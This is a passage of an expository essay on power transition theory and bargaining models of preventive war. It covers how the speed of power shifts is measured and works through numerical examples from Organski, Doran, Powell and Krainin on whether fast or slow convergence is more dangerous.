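# Speed of power shifts and the risk of war during transitions

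## What a power transition is and how its speed is measured

A power transition is the period in which a rising state catches up with the strongest state in an international order and may overtake it. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed a theory of war during such periods in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*, and Jacek Kugler, Ronald Tammen, Douglas Lemke and others have since developed it. They argue that a great war is most likely when the two states are roughly equal in power and the rising one is unhappy with the order that the other leads. Scholars have most often applied the theory to Germany and Britain before 1914, and now also to China and the United States. Some also argue that a transition is more dangerous when the rising state catches up quickly.

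### Hierarchy, parity and dissatisfaction

Organski pictured the world's states as a hierarchy. Chadwick (2002), summarising a 2000 book by Tammen and several co-authors, lists four layers. The dominant state, at the top, has the largest share of power resources and does most to set the rules. The great powers below it help to run the system and include its potential rivals. Middle powers have influence in their own regions but cannot challenge the dominant state, and small powers make up the rest. The resources are population, productivity and political capacity, meaning a government's ability to control what its country has. Population is the least volatile of these and political capacity the most. A state whose government gains control of existing resources can therefore presumably rise much faster than one that has to wait for its population to grow.

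*Power Transition Theory*, by Tammen, Kugler and Lemke, attributes movement within the hierarchy to differences in growth rates. A great power that grows faster than the dominant state for long enough becomes a challenger, a rising state strong enough to catch up. In any such pair, the declining state is the one losing relative power, whether or not it leads the order. The capability ratio is the rising state's measured power divided by the declining state's. Overtaking occurs when this ratio passes 1. Parity is the range around 1, defined here as 0.8 to 1.2. Many researchers likewise date parity from the point where the challenger has 80% of the leader's power.

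In power transition theory, parity alone does not make war likely. According to an essay on E-International Relations, a website for students of world politics, parity is the prerequisite and dissatisfaction the determinant. In a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory*, Organski observes that powerful, dissatisfied nations are usually those that grew up after others had settled the international order and shared out its benefits. He first proposed detecting dissatisfaction by checking whether a rising state lacked an alliance with the dominant one and whether it had had no say in creating the order. The dissatisfaction condition matters for interpreting his forecasts. Organski foresaw China's rise in 1958, but Kim and Gates (2015) point out in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* that he was cautious about predicting a war between China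 and the United States.

Balance-of-power theory, the main rival, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its proponents reason that under anarchy, the absence of any world government, a state with far more power than the rest will impose its will because nobody can stop it, so equality keeps the peace. Organski's followers reason that nobody attacks a leader who is far ahead, so equality is when a dissatisfied state can first hope to win. A textbook chapter, *The Balance of Power and War*, tests both ideas on pairs of states from 1816 to 2014 and finds some support for each. The stronger state in a pair started confrontations more often, as balance-of-power theorists expect, but lopsided pairs had fewer confrontations, as power transition theorists expect. In both analyses, the predicted chance of conflict barely changes with the balance of power. The test covers every pair of states, most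 of which were never in contention for the top, so it bears only loosely on Organski's theory. It also uses the level of the capability ratio and not its rate of change, so it can't show whether the speed of a power shift matters.

The claim about speed is separate from the claim about parity. Two states can reach the same ratio of 1 after ten years or after seventy. Someone can consistently believe that rough equality is dangerous however slowly it arrives, or that a sudden rise is dangerous while the rising state is still far behind. The two beliefs can even lead to opposite conclusions about whether a fast rise is safer than a slow one, because a fast riser spends less time near equality. Organski did think that speed adds to the danger, broadly because a quick rise leaves governments little time to adjust, but his theory does not depend on this claim. *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*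 (DiCicco and Levy 1999) uses the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's terms to describe power transition theory as a hard core of assumptions surrounded by testable auxiliary hypotheses. The speed claim seems to be one of the auxiliary hypotheses, since a researcher could drop it and keep hierarchy, parity and dissatisfaction intact.

### Putting a number on power

To test either claim, researchers need to measure power. A codebook from the University of Denver's Korbel School names the two measures they mostly use, the size of the economy and the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). Economic size usually means gross domestic product (GDP), converted between currencies at either market exchange rates or purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in prices. Researchers use it because a large economy can pay for a large army. The choice of conversion affects the measured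 speed of a power shift. If a currency loses a fifth of its value in a year, its country's GDP at market rates falls by a fifth, even though output is unchanged.

CINC comes from the Correlates of War Project, which collects data on wars and the states that fight them. The project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* has yearly figures from 1816 to 2022 for military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. A state's CINC score for a year is the average of its shares of the world total on these six measures. For example, a state with 30% of the world's military spending, 15% of its military personnel, 10% of its energy consumption, 20% of its iron and steel production, 5% of its urban population and 10% of its total population scores 0.15. If the dominant state scores 0.25, the capability ratio between them is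 0.6.

Because each share in CINC depends on the world total, a third country's steel boom shrinks every other country's steel share and so makes steel count for less in comparisons among those countries. The capability ratio of two states can therefore change in a year when neither state did. CINC also leaves out political capacity. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) acknowledges that effective institutions and competent elites contribute to power, but treats them as affecting how well a state uses its material capabilities, not as part of those capabilities. This definition is defensible, but it means the index omits the source of power that Chadwick lists as the most volatile, so a fast shift in political capacity may show up in the data late or not at all.

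Data errors that hardly affect measured levels of power can considerably distort the measured speed of change. The Correlates of War Project changed its source for urban population from 2002 onwards and warns that values may jump between 2001 and 2002 as a result. Where figures were missing, it often assumed a uniform rate of change between the known years, so some of the measured speed in the older data reflects that assumption. A typing error once gave Russia 15,200 in the military personnel column for 2000 instead of 1,004. According to the project, correcting it cut Russia's CINC score for that year from 0.11 to 0.05. In the uncorrected series, the error would have looked like a rapid power shift.

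*The Balance of Power and War* describes another measure, surplus domestic product, which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020. It is GDP minus what a country needs to keep its population alive. The chapter also reports that the various measures correlate strongly, so the choice among them rarely makes a large difference. That is probably true for levels of power, but it is less safe to assume for the speed at which power changes. Suppose a poor country produces 100 units and needs 60 for subsistence, leaving a surplus of 40. If output grows by 8% and the population stays the same, the surplus rises to 48, a 20% increase.

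### Three quantities that go by the name of speed

Even when they agree on how to measure power, writers on transitions use "speed" to mean at least three things: the difference between the two states' growth rates, the yearly change in the ratio of their capabilities, and the change in the expected outcome of a war from one round of bargaining to the next. These measures can give very different results for the same pair of states.

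If a challenger starts at half the size of the dominant state and grows by 8% a year while the dominant state grows by 2%, the ratio of their capabilities rises each year by a factor of 1.08/1.02, or about 1.059. After *t* years, the ratio is 0.5 × 1.059^*t*. It reaches 0.8 after a little more than 8 years, 1 after about 12 and 1.2 after about 15, so the two states spend about 7 years at parity, defined here as a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. If the challenger instead grows by 3%, the yearly factor falls to about 1.0098. The challenger then needs about 71 years to draw level, and the two states stay at parity for about 42 years. Young diplomats who negotiate at the start of the fast transition could well still be in office when it ends, but the slow transition will outlast their careers.

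**The growth gap** is the simplest of the three quantities. It is 6 percentage points in the fast case and 1 in the slow. It can be calculated from the two growth rates alone, but it doesn't show how close the two states are in power. A challenger with the same 8% growth but only a tenth of the dominant state's power also has a 6-point gap, and it would need about 40 years to catch up.

**The yearly change in the capability ratio**, unlike the growth gap, depends on how close the two states are. In the fast case the ratio rises by about 0.03 in the first year and by about 0.06 a year around parity, with both growth rates unchanged. The small challenger, at a tenth of the leader's size, adds only about 0.006 a year. The slow challenger adds about 0.01 a year once it has drawn level. The small state therefore rises faster when speed is measured by the growth gap, but the slow state near parity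 rises faster when it is measured by the change in the ratio. Two studies that code these same cases could disagree about which one was rapid without either being wrong.

The ratio's speed also depends on which state's power is in the numerator. If the dominant state's power is divided by the challenger's, the ratio falls from 2 to 1 in the fast case. It drops by about 0.11 in the first year and by half that near parity, so the same transition appears to slow down as the states converge. *The Balance of Power and War* avoids this problem in its test by taking the logarithm of the ratio. The logarithm changes by the same amount every year whichever state is in the numerator, and that amount is very nearly the growth gap. The first two quantities are therefore effectively the same in logarithms and differ only when a researcher uses the raw ratio.

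A different literature, which uses bargaining models of war, measures speed by **the change in the expected outcome of war**, meaning how much the rising state's prospects in a war improve between one round of bargaining and the next. In these models, two governments divide something that both want, and each could fight instead of accepting the other's offer. What a government will accept depends on how well it expects to do in a war. If power is shifting, current offers also depend on future prospects, because the rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. This commitment problem can lead the declining state to start a preventive war, fighting now to avoid facing a stronger rival later.

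Converting economic growth into this quantity requires two assumptions that the other measures don't need. One is how power turns into victory. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the pair's combined power, a challenger half the leader's size wins one war in three, and an equal challenger wins one in two. Its chances therefore improve by an average of about 1.4 percentage points a year in the fast case and about 0.2 in the slow case. If a material lead is more decisive, and the odds of winning are proportional to the cube of the capability ratio, the half-sized challenger wins only about one war in nine, and its chances rise by more than 3 points a year over the 12 years of the fast case. Carroll and Kenkel, whose 2019 measure *The Balance of Power and War* also describes, address this link directly by using machine learning to estimate from the CINC components how likely one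 state is to beat another.

The other assumption is the length of a round, the interval between one settlement and the next chance to revise it. A round has no fixed length in years. With a shift of 1.4 points a year, governments that can renegotiate annually face a small change each time. If a treaty prevents renegotiation for five years, they face a change of about 7 points at once. Krainin (2015) models power as shifting over many periods, partly to connect the long transitions Organski had in mind with the commitment problem.

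A country's war prospects can also change at a very different speed from its economy. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* compares Japan and West Germany in the 1980s with Iran. Japan and West Germany were growing quickly relative to the United States, but they chose not to build powerful militaries or nuclear weapons, and the shift in power was mild and gradual. Iran, if anything, was in relative economic decline, but going nuclear would have made it safe from an American invasion for the first time. The speed of Iran's rise in power was therefore zero or negative when measured by GDP, but could have been very high when measured by the expected outcome of an invasion.

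The bargaining argument also concerns the shifts leaders expect, which tables of past GDP don't record. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* identifies this as the main obstacle to testing the argument statistically, because researchers need to measure what leaders foresaw, not just observed power. Leaders looking at the same figures can expect very different shifts. Six years into the fast transition, the challenger has about 70% of the dominant state's power. A leader who expects the challenger's 8% growth to continue will forecast parity in another 6 years, while one who expects growth to fall to 3% will forecast it in about 36.

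## Why fast catch-up may be more dangerous

Two arguments support the claim that fast catch-up is more dangerous, and they make opposite assumptions about foresight. In the first, governments don't see the change coming, or see it too late to adapt, and they blunder or panic. In the second, everyone sees the change coming, and that leads the declining state to go to war.

### Too little time to adjust

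Organski worried about speed mostly because it leaves governments less time to adjust. He and Kugler touched on speed again in *The War Ledger* (1980). In a passage that P2P Foundation quotes, they wrote that the "manner and speed of national growth" change the resources a state can draw on, and they argued that a rival's gains can frighten other states into war. This adds to the danger in the usual account of power transition theory, where the dissatisfied challenger attacks once it can hope to win. Fear affects the states that are losing ground, and they may feel it well before parity.

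Organski's argument needs some account of what governments would do with more time, and the political scientist Charles Doran offers one in *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle*. He separates a state's power from its role, meaning the functions abroad that other governments accept it as performing, such as Russia's former position as protector of the Balkan Slavs. Roles change slowly because established states are reluctant to make room for a newcomer, and the newcomer sometimes prefers to put off the responsibility. A rising state therefore tends to have more power than role. A declining state tends to have more role than power, because its allies don't want it to step back and its elites have grown used to the benefits.

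If roles can only change slowly, the speed of a rise matters a great deal. In the fast transition described above, with growth of 8% a year against 2%, the challenger's share of the pair's combined power rises by about 1.4 percentage points a year for 12 years. If we assume, very crudely, that other governments let its influence grow by half a point a year, its influence will lag about 11 points behind its power by the time it equals its rival's power. The slow challenger, growing by 3% a year, gains less than a quarter of a point of combined power a year, so its influence can keep up throughout.

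Doran's example of a mishandled role is the run-up to the Crimean War. In 1852, Napoleon III pressed French claims in the Ottoman Empire as protector of the Latin Christians. Russia wanted equal recognition of its own claims, and when the Sultan refused, Russia occupied Moldavia and Wallachia. Neither Austria nor any other state managed to preserve Russia's role, discourage France's or arrange an orderly handover. The case shows how a dispute over role can lead to war, but states in relative decline caused this dispute, and no state was catching up quickly.

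### When the forecast fails

Doran's larger claim is about expectations. He measures a state's power as its share of the whole system's power, so the share rises when the state grows faster than the system. The share cannot keep rising at the same pace, because each extra point is harder to gain as the share gets larger. Even if every state's growth rate stays constant, a rising share climbs faster and faster, then more slowly, and finally falls as smaller, faster-growing states make up more of the system. Doran identifies four critical points on this path: the low point where the rise begins, the point where the rise starts to slow, the peak, and the point where the decline starts to slow.

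The fast transition can illustrate the second of these if we imagine that the two states are alone in the world. The challenger's share rises from 33% to 41% in six years, then to 50%, 58% and 66% over the next three six-year periods, for gains of 8.0, 8.5, 8.5 and 8.0 points. The gains start to shrink when the challenger overtakes the other state, although neither economy's growth rate has changed.

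According to Doran, leaders mostly forecast by extending the recent trend in a straight line, which is usually right. This method fails at the critical points, and the error grows the further ahead a government plans. In the example, a planner who extends the trend from the moment of overtaking expects the fast challenger to hold 84% of the pair's power 24 years later, when it will actually hold 80%. For the slow challenger, the same method is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point after 24 years and takes about 140 years to be off by 4 or 5 points. A fast riser and its rivals therefore reach the bend in the curve within the careers of the people who made the forecasts. Doran does not put it this way, but this is probably the best way to turn his theory into an argument about speed.

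He gives two reasons why the change comes as a shock. Economists who study business cycles have found that they can't predict turning points, so governments can't allow for one in advance. The turn also reverses a trend in expectations that has sometimes lasted for generations. A state whose prospects had seemed to improve every year finds that they have begun to worsen, perhaps while its economy is making its largest gains ever.

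Doran then describes how a shock can grow into a major war. The discovery causes anxiety and overreaction, and it exposes the gap between power and role, which governments could overlook while they expected it to close over time. Attitudes then harden until both the state that wants change and the state that wants to deter it come to accept a use of force they had thought unthinkable. He compares this reversal to the stock market collapse of 1929 and the rise in oil prices in 1979. These effects are worse when several great powers reach critical points at about the same time. He counts nine such points among the leading states in the 20 years after 1885.

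His most interesting case is Germany before 1914. Germany had long been dissatisfied with its role, but it could wait as long as it expected to keep gaining power. Its relative power peaked in the decade before the war, and waiting no longer made sense. He gives a similar account of Spain, whose power peaked around 1580 and which sent its Armada against England eight years later.

These cases are weaker evidence for the claim about fast catch-up than they may seem, because in both the danger came when a rise ended. On Doran's theory, a very fast rise that everybody expects produces no shock until it slows down, so the theory gives a reason to fear sudden changes of speed rather than speed itself. I am also inclined to discount the apparent link between critical points and wars. With four critical points for each state and half a dozen or more great powers, some critical point will fall shortly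 before almost any major war. The shares of power before 1815 are also Doran's own estimates.

Critics have also asked whether anyone could notice a critical point at the time. Doran admits that the change in power is nearly invisible where gains stop increasing, and in the example above the gains before and after that moment are both 8.5 points. He replies that the forecast still reverses. But leaders would have to make a new forecast to see the reversal, and they have little reason to do so while the figures look the same as before. The peak is a more plausible source of shock, because the state's share of power falls after it.

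Doran doubts that a declining state could rationally strike first. He argues that a state in a long decline never has a right moment to attack and has no good reason to assume that the rising state means it harm. Both objections are strong when the decline is slow, but theorists of bargaining and war have an answer to them when it is fast.

### Why a better bargain always exists

If governments weigh costs and benefits, war is a puzzle. Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so they could instead divide it roughly as the war would have and share what they saved. James Fearon set out this puzzle in a 1995 article, and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* works through it with two states that dispute a territory.

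Suppose the territory is worth 1, state A would win a war with a probability of 60%, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. Any division that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 is better for both than fighting. This range is 0.2 wide because the war would destroy 0.2 of the value. If B knows all this, its best choice is to offer A 0.48, and it prefers this to fighting no matter how little A held at the start.

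Powell argues that two governments can find a bargain better than war even when the prize, such as a holy city, can't be divided. They could hold a lottery that gives A the whole territory with a probability of 60%. Each would have the same chance of getting it as in a war, without the destruction. The same lottery would suit leaders who enjoy gambling. A bargain that beats war therefore always exists, and the difficulty is making the parties keep it. Powell compares this to a contract dispute, in which arbitration saves two firms money only if the loser can't ignore the ruling and go to court anyway. Governments have no court that can hold them to a bargain.

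Fearon's other main explanation for war is that a government may offer too little because it doesn't know how strong or determined its opponent is. Powell accepts that this causes wars, but he thinks it explains some of them badly. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made concessions partly to satisfy him. It became readier to fight as it learned more. By August 1939, it knew much more, and Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". To isolate causes of war other than ignorance, Powell studies models in which both governments know everything about each other, including how power will shift.

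### The promise a rising state can't keep

Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year forever, and both governments value a unit next year at 0.95 of a unit now. The stream is then worth 20 today. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 2 by fighting. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12 to the declining state and 0.3 × 20 − 2 = 4 to the rising state. Peace would give them 20 to share, 4 more than they would get in total by fighting.

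Now suppose both governments know that the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 70% to 45% next year and then stay there. From next year, the rising state could get 0.55 × 20 − 2 = 9 by fighting, so it will accept no less than 9 of the 20 that remain. The declining state can then get at most 11, which is worth 10.45 today. Even if the rising state gives up this year's entire prize, the declining state's total is 11.45, less than the 12 it can get by attacking now, so it attacks.

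The rising state gets 4 from the war instead of the 8.55 it would have had in peace. It would give up another 0.55 to avoid the war, but it has already handed over all of this year's prize, so anything more must come out of later years. It could promise to accept about 8.4 next year instead of 9. But next year it will be able to get 9 by threatening to fight, and nobody can make it keep its promise. The declining state knows this today, so it has no reason to rely on the promise.

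In the model, a declining state can have reason to strike even if its rival neither hates it nor plans to attack, which answers Doran's question about hostile intent. The declining state only has to believe that the rising state will bargain as hard as its new strength allows. The right moment to strike is just before a large drop in the declining state's power. In a gradual decline no such moment stands out, and Doran's objection holds.

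The argument assumes the rising state can hand over only so much at once. If it had some other wealth worth 0.55 and could transfer it immediately, the declining state would have no reason to attack. Powell gives this limit as much weight as the lack of a court to enforce agreements. Buying off a temporarily strong opponent takes several years of concessions, and power shifts before they are complete.

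### How large a shift is too large

The same reasoning gives a general threshold. Let *d* be the discount factor (0.95 above), *p* the declining state's chance of winning now, *s* the fall in that chance by next year, and *a* and *b* the costs of war to the declining and the rising state. Fighting now is worth *p*/(1 − *d*) − *a* to the declining state. The most it can get by waiting is the whole prize this year, plus whatever the rising state could not take by force from next year on. Fighting is the better choice, and peace cannot last, if

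*s* > ((1 − *d*)/*d*) × [(1 − *p*) + *a* + *d* × *b*].

With *d* = 0.95, *p* = 0.7 and *a* = *b* = 2, the right-hand side is 0.0526 × 4.2, or about 0.22. The declining state's chance of winning would have to fall by about 22 percentage points in one year, from 70% to 48%.

Powell's *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004) reaches the same condition in a different way. It uses the rising state's chance of winning, 0.3 here, and treats the cost of war as a fraction of each year's prize instead of a one-time cost. A cost of 2 spread over a stream worth 20 is a fraction of 0.1. War then follows if 0.95 × *s* exceeds 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.21, so the threshold is again 22 points. *War as a Commitment Problem* gives a different threshold because war there destroys part of the prize, so the winner bears the cost. If a fifth of the prize is lost and both governments are very patient, the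 threshold is 25 points.

Powell's more general result helps explain the size of the number. War becomes unavoidable when the rise in what one side can secure by force is larger than the surplus that peace offers both sides. In the example, the surplus is 4, and the rising state can secure 4 by force now. After a shift of 22 points, it could secure about 8.4 next year, which is worth 8 today. The increase is therefore 4, just equal to the surplus.

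The threshold depends far more on some assumptions than on others. Each row below makes only the stated change to the example.

| Change to the example | Fall in one year that makes war unavoidable |
|---|---|
| None | 22 points |
| War costs each side 1 | 12 points |
| War costs each side 4 | 43 points |
| War costs nothing | 2 points |
| Declining state's chance of winning is 50% | 23 points |
| Declining state's chance of winning is 90% | 21 points |
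| Discount factor is 0.90 | 46 points |
| Discount factor is 0.99 | 4 points |

How large a power shift must be to prevent a settlement depends mostly on how destructive governments expect a war to be. A small shift is enough if they expect a short war with light losses, because they then have little to gain from settling, but only an enormous shift is enough if they expect ruin.

The threshold barely moves as the declining state's chance of winning falls from 90% to 50%, so the current balance of power hardly matters and parity has no special place in this argument. In the same article, Powell also shows that the condition can never hold if power doesn't change. Two equal states can therefore stay equal forever without this cause of war arising, which differs sharply from Organski's theory.

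The effect of patience is less clear than the table suggests. The last two rows fix the cost of war at two years' worth of the prize while varying how much the future counts, so for patient governments that cost is small compared with everything they could win. If war instead does lasting damage, taking a tenth of the prize from each side every year as in Powell's version, the threshold falls only from 24 points with a discount factor of 0.90 to 20 points with one of 0.99. Patience makes leaders much more willing to start a preventive war only if they expect its costs to be temporary.

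The calculation favours peace by assuming that the rising state gives up the entire prize for a year, which few governments could do. If the declining state gets only 70% of the prize while it waits, the threshold falls only slightly, from 22 points to between 20 and 21, because one year is a small part of a stream worth 20.

A shift below the threshold means that a workable bargain exists, but ignorance or misjudgement can still cause a war.

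### How long a period lasts

"One year" in this calculation stands for one bargaining period, which is best understood as the time a state needs to notice a change, bargain over it and respond.

The threshold rises with the length of the period, but less than proportionally. In the example, it is about 20 points when governments can settle every month, 22 when they can settle every year, 32 every five years and 47 every ten years. The total grows because the rising state has more to hand over during a longer period. But the tolerable shift per year falls from 22 points with one-year periods to about 6 with five-year periods and under 5 with ten-year periods.

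Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 70% to 35% over five years, by 7 points each year. Governments that can renegotiate annually face steps of 7 points against a threshold of 22 or slightly more, and they can adjust the terms as they go. Governments that can settle only once in five years face a single step of 35 points against a threshold of 32, and the declining state attacks. The two pairs go through the same change in power at the same speed. (Small steps might still add up to a danger of their own, but that would be a different argument.)

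Organski's concern with time to adjust is closest to Powell's condition here, since in both a fast shift is dangerous if governments can't change their arrangements quickly enough. If wars come from shock, better forecasting helps, because leaders who see a change in the trend early can prepare for it. But if wars come from the commitment problem, better forecasting may hurt, because an accurate forecast of a large drop is what gives the declining state its reason to attack.

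The risk of war also depends on when a state discovers a rival's secret weapons programme. If it finds out only after the programme is complete, it is too late for a preventive attack. The risk is probably highest when the discovery comes early enough for an attack to work but too late for a negotiated settlement.

### Where shifts of that size come from

Powell's 2004 article finds the same mechanism in several models of domestic politics, where it is easier to see how power can change hands quickly.

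In a model of coups by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a poor majority governs during an economic crisis, when the rich could easily overthrow it. The majority would like to prevent a coup by promising several years of low taxes. But the crisis will probably end next year, and once the threat of a coup has passed, taxes will rise again. The rich expect this, so they stage a coup while they can. Fearon's model of separatist civil war has the same structure. A government that is briefly weak offers the rebels control of their region, but they fight on because they expect it to take the region back once it recovers. Fearon adds that ignorance of the other side's strength can't explain wars of this kind, since after a few years of fighting both sides know each other's strength very well.

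The best direct evidence comes from electoral politics. Rui de Figueiredo modelled political parties that can protect a policy from later repeal, but only by making it work less well. A party that expects to hold office for a long time has no need to do this. A party that is usually weak but happens to be in power does, because it will probably lose the next election. He found that American fiscal conservatives were significantly more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single items of spending, when their position in the state legislature was weak. This is good evidence that people lock in gains when they expect to lose power soon, but it involves no fighting, and the politicians could be fairly sure of what was coming.

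A state's chance of winning a war could fall by 20 points or more in a short time for a few reasons. One is an advantage to striking first. If a state would win 70% of the time by attacking first and 45% of the time by waiting to be attacked, its chance falls by 25 points in the time the other side takes to attack. Powell's 2006 article treats such cases as the same problem over a shorter period. Some concessions also shift power, such as giving up territory with military value. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a sudden drop, since they could take an invader's prospects from good to hopeless in one step, as in the comparison between Iran and the fast-growing economies of the 1980s.

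Economic growth is much less likely to shift power enough to cause war in this way. Powell reports his earlier judgement that shifts due to differences in growth look too small to do so, although he grants that plausible values for such simple models are extremely hard to find. The fast transition supports his judgement. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the pair's power, the challenger's chances improve by about 1.4 percentage points a year, while the threshold for war is more than 20 points. Even if governments could settle only once a decade, the shift would be about 14 points and the threshold about 49.

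Growth comes close to the threshold only when several favourable assumptions are combined. One is that the odds of winning are proportional to the cube of the capability ratio, which makes a material lead very decisive. Another is that governments can settle only once in ten years. Under both assumptions, the challenger's chance of winning rises by 30 percentage points in the first decade of the fast transition, just short of the threshold of 34. A challenger that grew by 10% a year instead of 8% would cross it.

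## Why slow convergence may be no safer

A slow shift gives governments more time to adapt, but it also prolongs the period in which war could break out. In the growth example, the fast challenger spends about 7 years at parity with the dominant state and the slow challenger about 42. If every year at parity carries some chance of war, the slow transition could be more dangerous, even if the risk in any single year seems low.

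### More years near parity

Few researchers have made this argument in print. Fogg (2009), in *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, credits it to a 1997 work by Alsharabati, who concluded that slower transitions make war more likely because the two states stay at parity longer, leaving more time for an incident to start a conflict. The incident might be a border clash or a quarrel between allies. When one state is much stronger, the weaker one will usually back down, since both governments know who would win. Fogg also cites William Reed, who explains that parity is different because governments judge each other's strength and resolve least accurately when they are nearly equal.

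The extra time could outweigh a lower yearly risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of war at parity is 3% a year in the fast transition and 1% a year in the slow one. The total risk is then about 19% for the fast pair over 7 years and about 34% for the slow pair over 42 years. For the fast transition to be equally dangerous overall, its yearly risk would have to be nearly 6%, almost six times that of the slow one.

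This factor of nearly six does not depend on how we define parity, because a wider or narrower band than 0.8 to 1.2 would lengthen or shorten both periods in the same proportion. It comes from the growth gap, which is 6 percentage points in one case and 1 in the other. If the only danger is that an incident sparks a war during parity, a faster shift is more dangerous overall only if the yearly risk rises more than in proportion to the speed.

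Fogg predicts that a faster shift is more dangerous overall, even though the two states spend less time at parity. He argues that a declining state whose chance to act is disappearing will buy arms and move troops towards the border, which makes the rising state less secure and leads it to do the same. Both then have less time to negotiate, and a small incident can escalate. The prediction is reasonable, but showing that faster shifts are more tense is not enough to support it. A sixfold increase in speed would have to make each year about six times as dangerous just to offset the shorter time at parity.

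The exposure argument also implies, strangely, that if equality is dangerous and the transition is coming anyway, the dominant state could reduce the risk of war by helping its rival grow faster. In *Regional Challenge*, Kugler and Tammen used forecasts of 5.5% annual growth for China and 3.5% for developed economies. If that gap lasted, China and the United States would spend about 21 years at parity. Another two percentage points of annual Chinese growth would cut this to about 11 years. Few people who worry about fast power shifts would recommend helping a rival grow, and whether they are right depends on how the yearly risk of war changes with the speed of the transition.

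The calculation assumes the same odds of war each year, and there are good reasons to doubt this. In power transition theory, only dissatisfied challengers are dangerous. Suppose half of all pairs carry no risk and the other half carry twice the average annual risk. The total risk is then about 18% for fast transitions and 29% for slow ones, a difference of 11 points instead of 15. Pairs that have survived 20 years at parity are mostly the harmless ones, so further years add little danger.

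The risk may also fall as the two governments get used to each other. If it fell by a twentieth every year in both transitions, the total risk would be about 17% for the fast one and 16% for the slow one, and the case against slow convergence would disappear. Kugler and Tammen offer some support for this possibility. They credit NATO with preventing another world war while power shifted among France, Britain and Germany, and they think the European Union grew out of that stability. They also argue that the longer China puts off using force over Taiwan, the better the chances of a settlement, because China's bargaining position keeps improving.

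But the same prospect can delay a settlement because, as Fogg points out, a rising state that expects to be stronger later will resist calls to negotiate now. Its rival then spends the extra years worrying instead of adjusting. Slow convergence can also stall, since with a growth gap of only one percentage point, a modest improvement in the dominant state's growth could keep the challenger near parity for much longer than 42 years.

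### Small losses that add up

A slow shift in power can still lead to war. Powell's threshold concerns how much the declining state's chance of winning falls in one bargaining period, and a slow shift stays below it every year. Krainin lets power shift over many periods and finds a condition under which war is unavoidable. This condition covers more cases than those in earlier models, including some where the shift is slow but persistent.

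The earlier example shows how this can happen. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning, and fighting now is worth 12 to it. Suppose its chance of winning falls by 4.7 points a year for ten years, to 23%. Each yearly fall is far below the one-year threshold of 22 points.

If the declining state keeps the peace, it can get at most the entire prize for ten years, which is worth about 8.03 today. After that, the rising state has a 77% chance of winning and could get 0.77 × 20 − 2 = 13.4 by fighting, so it will leave the declining state no more than 6.6 of the remaining 20, worth about 3.95 today. The declining state's total is therefore at most 11.98, slightly less than the 12 it gets by fighting now.

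Therefore, no division of the prize can keep the peace for all ten years. Waiting a year before attacking would not help the declining state either. Even if it received this year's entire prize, it would get about 11.5 by waiting, so it attacks at once.

For a fall of *S* in total over *n* years, with the same symbols as in the one-year condition, lasting peace is impossible if

*S* > (1/*d*^*n* − 1) × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *d*) × (*a*/*d*^*n* + *b*).

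With *n* = 1, this is Powell's threshold. With *n* = 10, the threshold is 46.8 points, so a fall of 47 points over ten years just exceeds it.

Peace is still possible if the same fall is spread over twenty years. Receiving the entire prize for those twenty years is worth about 12.8 today, already more than the declining state could get by fighting, and its share of the prize afterwards adds another 2.4. The rising state can offer enough because it has twice as long to hand over the prize.

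This calculation also changes the conclusion about the earlier case of a fall from 70% to 35% over five years, which seemed safe with yearly renegotiation. The fall totals 35 points, which exceeds the five-year threshold of 32. Renegotiating more often doesn't help if both sides can foresee the full fall, because the most the rising state can concede in five years is the whole prize for those years.

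With these values, the slowest steady fall that rules out lasting peace is about 4.4 points a year, kept up for 15 years. This yearly rate is a fifth of the one-year threshold. Krainin's result widens the range of dangerous shifts considerably, but in this example, if the fall is slower than 4.4 points a year, the two governments can always find a division that both prefer to war.

The limit depends on the declining state's initial strength, which hardly affected the one-year threshold. If its chance of winning starts at 90%, a fall of about 2.8 points a year for 20 years rules out lasting peace. If its chance starts at 50%, the fall has to be about 6.6 points a year for 7 years. A state with a large lead gives up more by waiting, and its rival has to concede more every year to make waiting worthwhile. In a slow shift the commitment problem is therefore worst well before parity, whereas the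 exposure argument puts the danger at parity.

The limit also assumes that the rising state can hand over the entire prize every year, which is hard to believe over a decade or two. If it can give up no more than 70% of the prize in any year, the ten-year threshold falls from 47 points to 27, and the twenty-year threshold is 38. The 47-point fall over twenty years then does rule out lasting peace. With this cap, the slowest dangerous fall is about 1.8 points a year, sustained for 25 years. The assumption made almost no difference over a single year, but it matters a great deal over a long shift.

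Economic growth also looks somewhat more dangerous than it did under the one-period condition. In the fast transition, if the odds of winning are proportional to the cube of the capability ratio, the dominant state's chance of winning falls by about 43 percentage points in the first 13 years. That exceeds the threshold for the period, which is about 40 points even if the challenger can hand over the entire prize. Growth can therefore cause war even if governments are free to settle every year. If each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined power, the shift in the fast transition falls far short of the threshold.

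### Why war may come late

Krainin's other result is that a power shift may cause war only after a delay. This seems odd at first, because both governments know from the start how power will shift, and a declining state that expects war would apparently do better to fight while it is strongest.

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning starts at 80% and falls by 1 point a year for ten years, to 70%. It then falls by 4.7 points a year for another ten years, to 23%. From year ten onwards this is the case we just worked through, so war breaks out in year ten.

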